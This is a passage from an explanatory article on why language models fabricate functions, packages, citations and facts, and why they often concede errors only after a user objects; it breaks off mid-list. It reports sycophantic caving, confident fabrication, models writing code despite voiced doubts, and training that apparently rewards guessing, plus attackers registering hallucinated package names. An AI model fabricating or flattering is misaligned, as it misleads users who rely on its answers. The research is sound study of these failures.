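# Why language models often correct their errors only after a user objects

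## The pattern and the terms needed to describe it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes refer to things that do not exist, such as a software function, a citation or an event. Such content is a fabrication, though many papers call it hallucination. The model usually presents it in the same tone as its correct statements, and often acknowledges the error only after the user objects. It then tends to concede at once, apologize and give a new answer. Users reasonably wonder why a model that concedes so quickly did not avoid the error, or at least flag it.

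An example with an invented Python library, Rowbank, shows the usual pattern. A user asks for code that loads a spreadsheet and removes duplicate rows. The model writes a few plausible lines, including a call to `rowbank.drop_repeats()`, and says this function keeps the first copy of each row. Rowbank has no such function. The user runs the code, gets an error, and tells the model that `drop_repeats` doesn't exist. The model says the user is right, apologises for the confusion and offers `rowbank.unique_rows()` instead.

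The experience is common enough that Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, assumes readers have seen the reply "you're exactly right, I got that wrong", and adds that another error often follows. This is a reporter's observation rather than a measured frequency.

"Post-hoc backfilling" is an informal name for the pattern. The name implies that the model had some idea of the gap and filled it in afterwards, but the Rowbank exchange gives no evidence for this. Researchers study the parts of the pattern separately, under other names. The invented function is a fabrication. The confident sentence about which copy it keeps is an instance of snowballing, in which a model makes further false claims to stay consistent with an earlier wrong answer. If the model had withdrawn the function before the user replied, that would have been self-correction,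 a revision made without outside information about whether the answer was wrong. The quick concession may be partly due to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user's stated view whether or not it is right.

### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a reply of *n* tokens *y* following an input *x*, this gives

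P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The input, called the context, consists of the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Each factor in the product is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. Once `drop_repeats` is in the text, everything after it depends on it, including the explanation of what `drop_repeats` does. Ordinary generation has no step for deleting earlier text, so a model can retract a claim only by writing more text.

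A language model receives a chat as one long document with labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how special tokens mark where each user or model turn begins. These labels are conversational roles, and *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists four for the chat format: system for standing instructions, user for outside input, assistant for the model's previous output, and tool for the results of programs the model has called. When the Rowbank user complains, the model's input contains the original request, the faulty code under the assistant label, and the complaint under the user label. The model therefore writes its second reply from a different text, in which a report of the failure follows the wrong function name.

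Training determines which continuations are likely. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, articles, code and forum conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that the pretrained model already works as a rudimentary assistant if someone formats the input as a dialogue and lets the model complete the assistant's turn. Developers then train it further. Fine-tuning on example conversations teaches it to produce similar replies. Training on human preferences uses people's judgments of which replies are better to make the preferred kind more likely. Both kinds of data once had to come from people, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert) describes how cheaper synthetic data has since removed that need.

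Marks and colleagues think of the trained model as continuing the part of an "Assistant" character, though they are unsure how complete an account this is. On this view, the model is likely to apologise and try something else when told that its code fails, because a courteous expert would do so, whether or not it could have found the fault beforehand. Preference training may also encourage this response. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) repeats the explanation of Sharma and colleagues that human raters, and the automated scorers trained on their ratings, favour agreeable answers over correct ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that preferences are to blame.

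Developers train reasoning models to write out their working at length before the final answer. These models still generate one token at a time, but they can write down a doubtful function name and reject it before answering the user. The extra text adds no new facts about Rowbank unless the model can also open the documentation or run the code.

### Four questions about the Rowbank exchange

The everyday account, in which the model knew all along and admitted it only under pressure, runs together four questions that have separate answers.

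**Could the model have recognised the error beforehand?** The exchange does not settle this, because the model could have produced the same apology whether or not anything in its computation had marked `drop_repeats` as doubtful. A better test would be to ask in a new conversation whether Rowbank has such a function. If the answer is no, the information was available and the first reply failed to use it. If the answer is yes, the correction probably depended on the user's error report. Even then, it is hard to define what it would mean for the model to have known. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, followed four common measures of a model's confidence through the same conversations, including the confidence it states in words and the probability it assigns to its own answer being true, and found that they moved differently on the same turns.

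A challenge is any user message that questions or rejects the previous answer. It may carry information or only express displeasure. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of feedback: users may tell the model how to fix the problem, only point out the problem, or only say that the model is wrong. A message of the last kind, with no evidence and no alternative, is a bare challenge. The Rowbank user gave more information by naming the faulty call and reporting the result of a test that the model had not run. But the message contained no supplied answer, meaning an alternative that the user states, right or wrong.

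A correction is weaker evidence that a model can fix its own errors when the user has supplied the answer. In one of the real conversations in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11, the student asked whether it was not 12.167, and ChatGPT apologised and repeated the student's figure. Tran separates the objection from the answer that may come with it, and finds that for short factual questions the supplied answer accounts for nearly all of the repaired errors. Experiments can also miss this distinction. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark that objects to a model's answers and records whether they change, compared objections made before and after the model had answered. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* attributes most of the reported effect of timing to wording, because only one of the two templates named a target answer.

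A request to look again can be enough to make a model correct its errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, and the larger of their two models repaired 86% of them when simply asked to improve the answer, compared with 96% when given feedback.

A reply counts as a revision only if it changes the substance of the model's claim, not just the tone. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) classify the claim as maintained, softened, dropped or replaced, and score the apology separately. In their example, a model is told that London is completely false as the capital of the UK. It may apologise and switch to Edinburgh, or apologise and repeat that the capital is London. Across 14 models, 59% of explicit apologies came with the original claim intact.

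In the Rowbank exchange, the model apologised and also revised its answer by replacing the function. The revision may have been shallow. If Rowbank has no single command for removing duplicates, the model changed only the name to `unique_rows` and still wrongly assumed that such a command exists.

Nothing in the exchange shows that the new answer was right. The error message ruled out only one name, and the model had no more documentation on the second attempt than on the first. To check the answer, the user has to run the code again or look the function up. The model could also abstain by saying it does not know whether Rowbank has such a function and suggesting the manual. The user would then have no new answer to check, but also no working code, which is presumably part of why a confident second guess looks more helpful.

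### The four transitions after a challenge

An answer can be right or wrong before a challenge and right or wrong after it, which gives four possible transitions. All four could have happened with Rowbank. Even if the first answer had been right, the user could have objected to it, because a real function can fail for someone who has an old version installed.

| Transition | What it would look like with Rowbank | Names in research |
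|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | The replacement function exists and works | Correction, recovery, "progressive" sycophancy |
| Wrong to wrong | The replacement is also invented, or the model insists on the original | Stay-wrong |
| Right to wrong | The original function exists in newer versions, but the model withdraws it and invents another | Caving, flipping, "regressive" sycophancy |
| Right to right | The model keeps the function and suggests updating the library | Stay-correct |

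The terms "progressive" and "regressive" come from SycEval, which counts any change in correctness as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this gives the same label to yielding to pressure and accepting a valid correction. The objection seems right, because a model that abandons `drop_repeats` after reading a real error message has done what it should.

Whether challenges help on the whole depends on two of the transitions at once. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that a challenge turns right, and *k* the share of right answers that it turns wrong. Accuracy then changes by

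(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive only when *a* is below c / (c + k). Take a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right. If challenges repair 40% of its 20 errors and overturn 10% of its 80 correct answers, it gains eight and loses eight. Sixteen answers have changed and accuracy has not moved. The formula also means that the better a model is to begin with, the more a given tendency to give way will cost.

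Measured rates fall on both sides of the break-even point. In Lee's tests, the side depends on how long a reply the model may write. The two models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) dropped right answers at about three times the rate at which they corrected wrong ones. At those rates, a challenge improves accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the challenged answers were right.

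Outside the laboratory, users choose which answers to challenge, so the relevant *a* is the accuracy of the answers they pick. An exploratory analysis in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), which used a language model to judge correctness, suggests that users are only slightly more likely to challenge wrong answers than right ones. When the assistant had disagreed with them, real users pushed back in 24% of cases where it was wrong and 19% where it was right. When it had endorsed their position, the figures were 12% and 7%. Disagreement prompted pushback more than error did, which leaves many chances for the assistant to change a right answer to a wrong one.

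Yet people seem to remember mostly the change from wrong to right, probably because they can see it from beginning to end. This explanation is inferred from what users notice, not from any study of their memory. The change starts with an error that the user caught, and most failures never get that far. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of those that contained a failure, the user gave no sign of a problem. Failures included more than false statements, and many of the conversations ended after one message, so the user had no chance to object. Among longer conversations with a failure, the figure was still 50%. Newer models failed far less often on a sample of the same prompts, but most of their remaining failures were still of this silent kind.

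Catching an error takes knowledge or practice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found factual claims in 12 responses, nine of which contained a mistake. Two users preferred the option with the most mistakes, while an expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it fabricated something. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), 59% of the failures that the most skilled users encountered were visible in the conversation, compared with 12% for the least skilled.

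Code is a partial exception, because a call to a missing function fails when the program reaches it, even if no user has noticed the error. That may be why so many of the familiar examples come from coding. Programmers don't necessarily read the model's output more critically. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found that users were slightly less likely to question the model's reasoning when the conversation produced code, a document or other finished work, though they may have been testing the work elsewhere.

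What a user notices and remembers depends as much on how an exchange ends as on how it begins. After a successful correction, the code runs and the user has proof that the objection was justified. A wrong replacement can also be memorable if it fails as quickly as the first answer did. But when the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the new answer matches the user's mistaken belief, so the user has little reason to check further. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on flawed chains of reasoning, found that people who agreed with a model's output trusted it more and detected fewer of its errors.

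When a model stands by its answer after an objection, a user who already thinks the answer is wrong can't easily tell whether the model is defending an error or a correct answer. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants pushed back on answers they believed were wrong, and the model responded with flattery and further persuasion instead of a correction.

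## How models come to invent functions, packages and facts

The Rowbank exchange would have gone differently if the model had begun by saying that it knew of no function for removing duplicates. Standard coding tests show little about whether a model can say when it knows of no suitable function, because almost all of them contain only solvable tasks. They also give failing code the same score whether the cause is an ordinary bug or a function that does not exist.

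In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) avoided this problem by making requests that nobody could fulfill. Code presented as meeting such a request nearly always relies on something false, so they only needed to measure whether the model pointed this out.

### Requests that no code can satisfy

They wrote 270 requests by hand, in six programming languages, and noted what was wrong with each. Some ask for something theoretically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others ask the model to use a package, compiler option or language feature that sounds real but isn't. (A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python.) The rest include misspelled package names and modified textbook problems. Another 91 requests served as controls,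 each made by slightly editing an impossible request to make it possible, for instance by replacing an invented package with a real one.

All 17 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and they ranged from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the 6,137 responses with access to the notes. Dasu and colleagues separate fabrications from ordinary errors by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on. Such a debugger could correct a wrong boundary in a sorting routine, but it could not create a missing module.

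The models answered 54% of the 270 requests with fabrications and refused 31%. In the other 15%, they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled name. MiniMax-M3 fabricated least often, on 23% of the requests, and CodeLlama 7B most often, on 90%. The models could probably have refused more often without turning down reasonable work, since only one of the 1,547 responses to the controls was a wrongful refusal. About 5% of the control responses contained fabrications even though a real solution was available.

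In one of the 270 requests, a user on a deadline wanted to load environment variables (settings a program reads from its surroundings) with the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`. No such package exists, though its name resembles that of dotenv, a popular real package. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an install command and a line of code to load the package. It also listed options for the file path, text encoding and debug mode, added a TypeScript version, and warned against committing the settings file to version control. Sixteen of the 17 models answered the request as if the package existed.

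The warning is good advice, and the three options exist in the real dotenv. The response reads like documentation because much of it was probably carried over from a different package's documentation. The user's message had already put the false name into the context, and a request to use a package is usually followed by an explanation of how to use it.

MiniMax-M3 similarly described `@secure-io/sanitize`, another nonexistent package, as a Microsoft library. A reader who trusts Microsoft has less reason to look the package up.

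### Size, spelling and phrasing

Larger models did better, but much more so on some requests than on others.

| Model size | Fabricated on theoretical impossibilities | Fabricated on plausible but nonexistent things | Of these, npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion and above | 32% | 61% | 85% |

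A likely reason is that textbooks, lectures and forums often repeat the famous impossibility results, while nobody publishes a page saying that `dotenv-vault-lite` does not exist. A model could infer this only from the absence of the name in its training data, and many real packages are barely mentioned there either.

The size comparison has weaknesses. The trend for nonexistent things falls just short of statistical significance, and Dasu and colleagues ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters with compressed weights but the larger ones at full precision, so the effects of size and compression can't be separated. Individual models also depart from the averages. DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated on all 22 requests for nonexistent npm and Rust packages, while the smaller MiniMax-M3 did so on half of them. MiniMax-M3 is a reasoning model, and long deliberation may explain its result, though it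 also used its whole output allowance on 28 of the 361 prompts without answering. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, also a reasoning model, fabricated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for a non-reasoning model of the same size.

Whether the models fabricated seems to have depended more on how suspicious a request looked than on whether anyone could fulfil it. They fabricated in 14% of cases when the user misspelled the name of a real package, but in 94% when the user gave a well-spelled name that nobody had ever published on npm. A misspelling is easier to catch because it resembles a familiar name, while an invented name such as `express-fastrouter` follows the usual conventions and has no obvious correct version to compare it with.

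Fabrication rates also varied with the phrasing of the request. Models fabricated 64% of the time when users asked for an example "for our internal docs", and 43% of the time when users said they were learning the language. Pressure did not explain this, since requests that mentioned a deadline or a tech lead fell in between. Dasu and colleagues suggest that a request phrased as routine work sounds already approved, whereas a question leaves the matter open. However, each request appeared in only one phrasing, so the comparison is between different requests, and the 21-point gap has a wide margin of error, from 8 to 34 points. The choice of request accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model for 15%.

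### Doubts that did not stop the code

Dasu and colleagues also labelled how the model behaved in each fabricated response. In 66% of them, it presented the code as if it were correct, with no caveat. In 19%, it warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. In 13%, it solved a different problem without mentioning the change. The rest were unusable, for instance because they contained only placeholders.

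In these 19% of responses, the model expresses doubt before it starts the code and then writes the code anyway, so a lack of information cannot fully explain the error. If a user later objected that the package was missing, and the model apologised and agreed, the apology would add little to what the first reply already said.

The responses without a caveat are as hard to interpret as the Rowbank apology, because they don't show whether anything in the model's computation had marked the name as doubtful.

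Doubts were rarer for errors like the one in the Rowbank exchange. The published breakdown implies that the models' output included a doubt in about 13% of fabrications that installed, imported or called something nonexistent, compared with about 25% of fabrications that would run but could not do what was claimed.

Stronger models hedged more. Only 4% of the fabrications by the two weakest models came with a caveat, compared with 29% for the three models that fabricated least. Dasu and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model first learns to notice a suspect request and later learns to act on it. That is plausible, but the evidence compares different models at one point in time instead of following one model through training, and the correlation across all 17 is weak. A caveat may also be a stock phrase, so one would want to see whether the same models omit it when the package is real.

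The behaviour labels are the least certain part of the study. One of the researchers labelled 138 responses by hand, and the judging model agreed on 94% of the outcomes (fabrication, refusal or correct answer). On behaviour, it agreed on only 67% of the 42 responses that both had classed as fabrications, so the shares of 66% and 19% are rough. The judging model also received the note explaining what was wrong with each request, which may have biased it towards the expected verdict. Since the study covers only open-weight models, its rates may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

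### Names that the models introduced themselves

In most of these tests the false name came from the user, so a fabrication was partly a failure to contradict the user. But the Rowbank model invented `drop_repeats` on its own. An earlier study, *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), measured this kind of invention. They gave 16 models ordinary programming questions, collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and checked the packages that the models recommended against the official registries. Of the 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist, with 205,474 distinct invented names among them.

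Those models are now old. Even then, the rate was about 5% for the commercial ones, compared with about 22% for the open-source ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 24.7% for Python across eight models, but some of these are very small, so it does not show that the problem has grown. That figure also depends heavily on what is counted as an invention. It rises to 32.3% if it includes modules that come with Python, which do not need to be in the registry.

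Software normally picks each token with some randomness, but this seems to explain only some invented names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 39% of cases the name never came back, which looks like chance. In 43% it came back all ten times, so it was evidently the likely continuation, and always choosing the most probable token would not have prevented it.

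Few of the invented package names were misspellings. Only 13% were within one or two characters of a real package's name, and nearly half differed from the closest real name by six characters or more. About 9% of the invented Python package names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

The repetition creates a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models keep inventing and wait for people to install it. The researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under one such name, `huggingface-cli`, and it got 30,000 downloads in three months (Willison, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*). Software can restrict the model to names in the registry, as in *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), but this doesn't help if an attacker has already registered the name.

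Spracklen and colleagues also ran a test like the one suggested earlier for Rowbank. They took real and invented package names from the models' code and asked four of the models, one name at a time, whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and a DeepSeek model were right more than 75% of the time, including on names from their own code. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. In *Package Hallucinations*, a shorter account of the same work, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) report a self-detection rate of about 80% for the ChatGPT and DeepSeek models. They consider it inconsistent for a model to recommend a package confidently and reject it when asked.

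This is good evidence that the models often had usable information about names they had invented, but it doesn't show that this information affected the code they wrote. Unlike a request for code, the direct question raises the possibility that the package does not exist. Some of the accuracy may also come from recognising famous packages and rejecting everything unfamiliar, which would work well on this sample but would wrongly reject obscure packages that exist.

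Spracklen and colleagues had the DeepSeek model check its own package names and try again, up to five times, whenever it rejected one. This reduced its rate of invented packages only from 16.1% to 13.0%.

### Why pretraining leads to false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that there is a relation between judging whether a name is valid and generating one. Their proof concerns pretraining and makes the generous assumption that the training text contains no errors.

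Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and some false. Any language model can serve as a classifier for them, because it assigns each statement a probability. If there are |E| false statements, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Now test this classifier on a mixture that is half valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half false ones, drawn at random. Call its error rate on this test err_c, the number of valid statements |V|, and the probability that the model generates a false statement err. Then

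err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training distribution those statements make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions simply by scaling those probabilities up or down.

The factor of two comes from the way the test is built. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but if the classifier accepts it, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. Valid statements that the classifier rejects lead to the same result for a different reason. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements the right total probability as a group, but it gives each valid one very little, so most of the total must go to false ones.

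A question about a person's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong on 40% of the test, a perfectly calibrated model would generate a false date at least 2 × 0.4 − 2/364, or about 79%, of the time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

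A model's accuracy on facts like these, which follow no pattern, depends on how often each fact appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate of false answers after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items have turned up only once, many more have probably not turned up at all. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because those facts appear often in the data.

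Function names in a little-used library seem partly arbitrary and partly predictable. Whether Rowbank calls its function `drop_repeats` or `unique_rows` is nearly arbitrary, like a birthday, and the documentation may be the only place that mentions it. But function names also follow conventions, which models learn well, so a wrong guess will usually look right. Kalai and colleagues did not test this extension of their argument.

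Rarity doesn't explain every fabrication. Models often invent citations, even though publications usually appear in many places, such as author pages, reference lists and catalogues. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the fault may lie in how models store such facts. A neural network stores them less reliably than a simple database of titles does.

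### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Developers use the later stages of training partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that many remain because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer would therefore average 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, and guessing scores better at any confidence above zero. The 2025 paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

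The remedy they propose is a penalty for wrong answers, stated openly in the question. Choose a threshold *t*, the confidence above which a guess should be worthwhile, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) The guess at 30% confidence now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so abstaining is clearly better.

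| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Coding benchmarks give the same incentive. If a task has hidden tests and the model isn't sure what a function is called, a plausible name might work, while "I don't know" is certain to fail. Because nearly all the tasks in these benchmarks are solvable, refusing almost never earns credit. A model selected on such tests should therefore refuse almost nothing, and the models in Dasu and colleagues' study behaved this way on the controls.

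### How often models get facts wrong

In the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues report results for four leading models of 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They give each model's accuracy and a score that subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions can be calculated from these two figures.

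| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

These rates are for obscure questions, not everyday use, and all four developers have since released newer models. Kalai and colleagues also used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison between the models. The table still shows how much the ranking depends on the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on accuracy but second when a point is deducted for each wrong answer. It abstained on a third of the questions and was still wrong on nearly half of those it answered, so abstaining prevented only some of its errors.

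Developers might hesitate to reduce guessing because doing so can lower a model's rank on leaderboards that measure accuracy. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With this safeguard, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%.

Telling the models about the penalty made them abstain more, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Stating the penalty is evidently of limited use when a model overestimates its chance of being right.

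### Objections to the account

Some researchers think fabrication has deeper causes than scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some fabrication, and that incentives make it worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of its 2025 paper for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

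The two positions are closer than they sound. The mathematical bound applies to models that stay calibrated to their training text. A program that answers only from a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never fabricate anything, but it would be of little use for most of what people ask. Errors are hard to avoid in a model that is built to answer nearly everything.

A bigger gap in the argument is that the experiments in the Nature article did not test whether leaderboard scoring leads developers to produce models that fabricate more. The experiments changed the instructions given to finished models, rather than training one model under ordinary scoring and another with penalties and comparing how much each fabricated. It is still reasonable to think that developers favour models that score well, and that this selection rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues also concede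 that users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be, so tests that spell out the penalty are less like ordinary use.

The scoring also explains the guessing better than the confident tone. When automated tests decide whether code passes, a warning beside the code that a function may not exist would not lower the model's score. Yet two thirds of the fabrications in the study by Dasu and colleagues had no such warning. Something else probably contributes, perhaps preference training that favours confident answers.

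*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closer to testing the role of training. Naboulsi asked twelve open-weight models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The models included versions saved before and after the later training stages. A third of the questions had well-known sources to cite, a third had only obscure ones, and a third had none. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in the versions with only pretraining and 56.7% in those with further training. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the model that judged the citations sometimes failed to confirm that a real work existed.

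Part of the rise is probably due to the further-trained versions citing more, which gave them more chances to fabricate. Asking for citations also sharply increased fabrication in these versions, and a control that asked only for a longer answer showed that length did not fully explain the increase.

This supports the idea that later training can encourage fabrication, but it does not establish the cause. Naboulsi had predicted that further training would increase fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, and this did not happen. Instruction-following could also explain the results, because a model trained to do as it is told will supply citations when asked, whether or not it has any. Researchers would have to change the reward during training to find out whether it is responsible. Instruction-following would also explain much of what happened with `dotenv-vault-lite`,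 where the user asked for code that used the package and the model wrote it.

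## What a model can tell about an error before, during and after writing it

When Spracklen and colleagues asked models about package names one at a time, most of the models could reject names they had invented. These models had usable information in some form, but the result doesn't show when they had it. A model might have it as soon as it reads the request, lose the chance to use it while writing, or be able to get it only by examining a finished answer. Researchers have studied all three points, some by asking the model further questions and others by reading its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token on the way to predicting the next one.

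### Before: a familiar name with no facts behind it

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has no information about a sportsman called Michael Batkin. When Anthropic researchers gave it an unfinished sentence about which sport Batkin plays, it filled in pickleball. When they asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happens inside the model when it gives the chat answer. They built an imitation of the model from features, which are components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a type of statement. They then mapped which features strengthen or suppress others, and tested the map by changing the same features in the real model.

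In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default because the chat format activates them. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activity. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers basketball. When Lindsey and colleagues switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model gave a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing those features sometimes made it answer the Jordan question with words like "Hypothetical".

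This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact the user wants. The researchers asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study. Several of the features for known names and answers were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

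Something similar could happen with software. A request that mentions a popular library might suppress the model's tendency to decline, even if it has no information about the function it names. The nonexistent `dotenv-vault-lite`, for instance, contains the name of a popular package. This is a guess, since the study's examples were all people.

The evidence for the circuit has limits. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose successful examples to publish. They also had to change the features by much more than their normal activity, and switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

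A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found comparable features in smaller open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They counted a basketball player, film, song or city as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another to Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine", none of which exist. Strengthening the second feature in the smallest Gemma model made it decline nearly every question. They had found both features in the version of Gemma with only pretraining, but the features also affected whether the chat version declined, which suggests that fine-tuning used a recognition mechanism that already existed.

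Whether a model recognises a name is a rough guide to whether its answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a more specific signal at the last position before the answer begins, and found a feature that separated upcoming errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.73. This means that the feature would give a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time. Random guessing would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1.

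Developers can also train a model to make this prediction. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained models to predict, from the question alone, what share would be right. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but without further training it scored 0.69 on Python programming tasks and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage.

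A predictor like this may have learned which questions are hard for everyone rather than which ones this particular model can answer. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each was only somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's. *HARISSA* (2026) shows that the problem depends on the subject. A classifier given only the text of the question scored 0.74 on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks but 0.53 on medical exam questions. The wording of a reasoning task often shows how hard it is, while a medical question is hard for a model that hasn't learned the relevant fact.

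Other work from 2026 finds signals slightly later, after the model has started writing but before it commits to an answer. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a model working on maths problems first asks a teacher questions, and its hidden states at that stage help to predict whether its final answer will be right. The predictions improved with model size. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined hidden states 48 tokens into a model's reasoning, in cases where it had not yet stated an answer. They predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a simple classifier that counted words in the same text. But the hidden states predicted correctness no better than a fine-tuned language model reading the text, so much of the signal may have been in the text itself. Some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question, which the question's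 general difficulty can't explain. These figures are uncertain because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong.

### During: answering first and justifying afterwards

A weak warning before the answer is of little use if the model commits itself in its first word. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what happens next, and gave snowballing its name. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and for GPT-4:

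- The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. The answer was always yes.
- The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The answer was always no.
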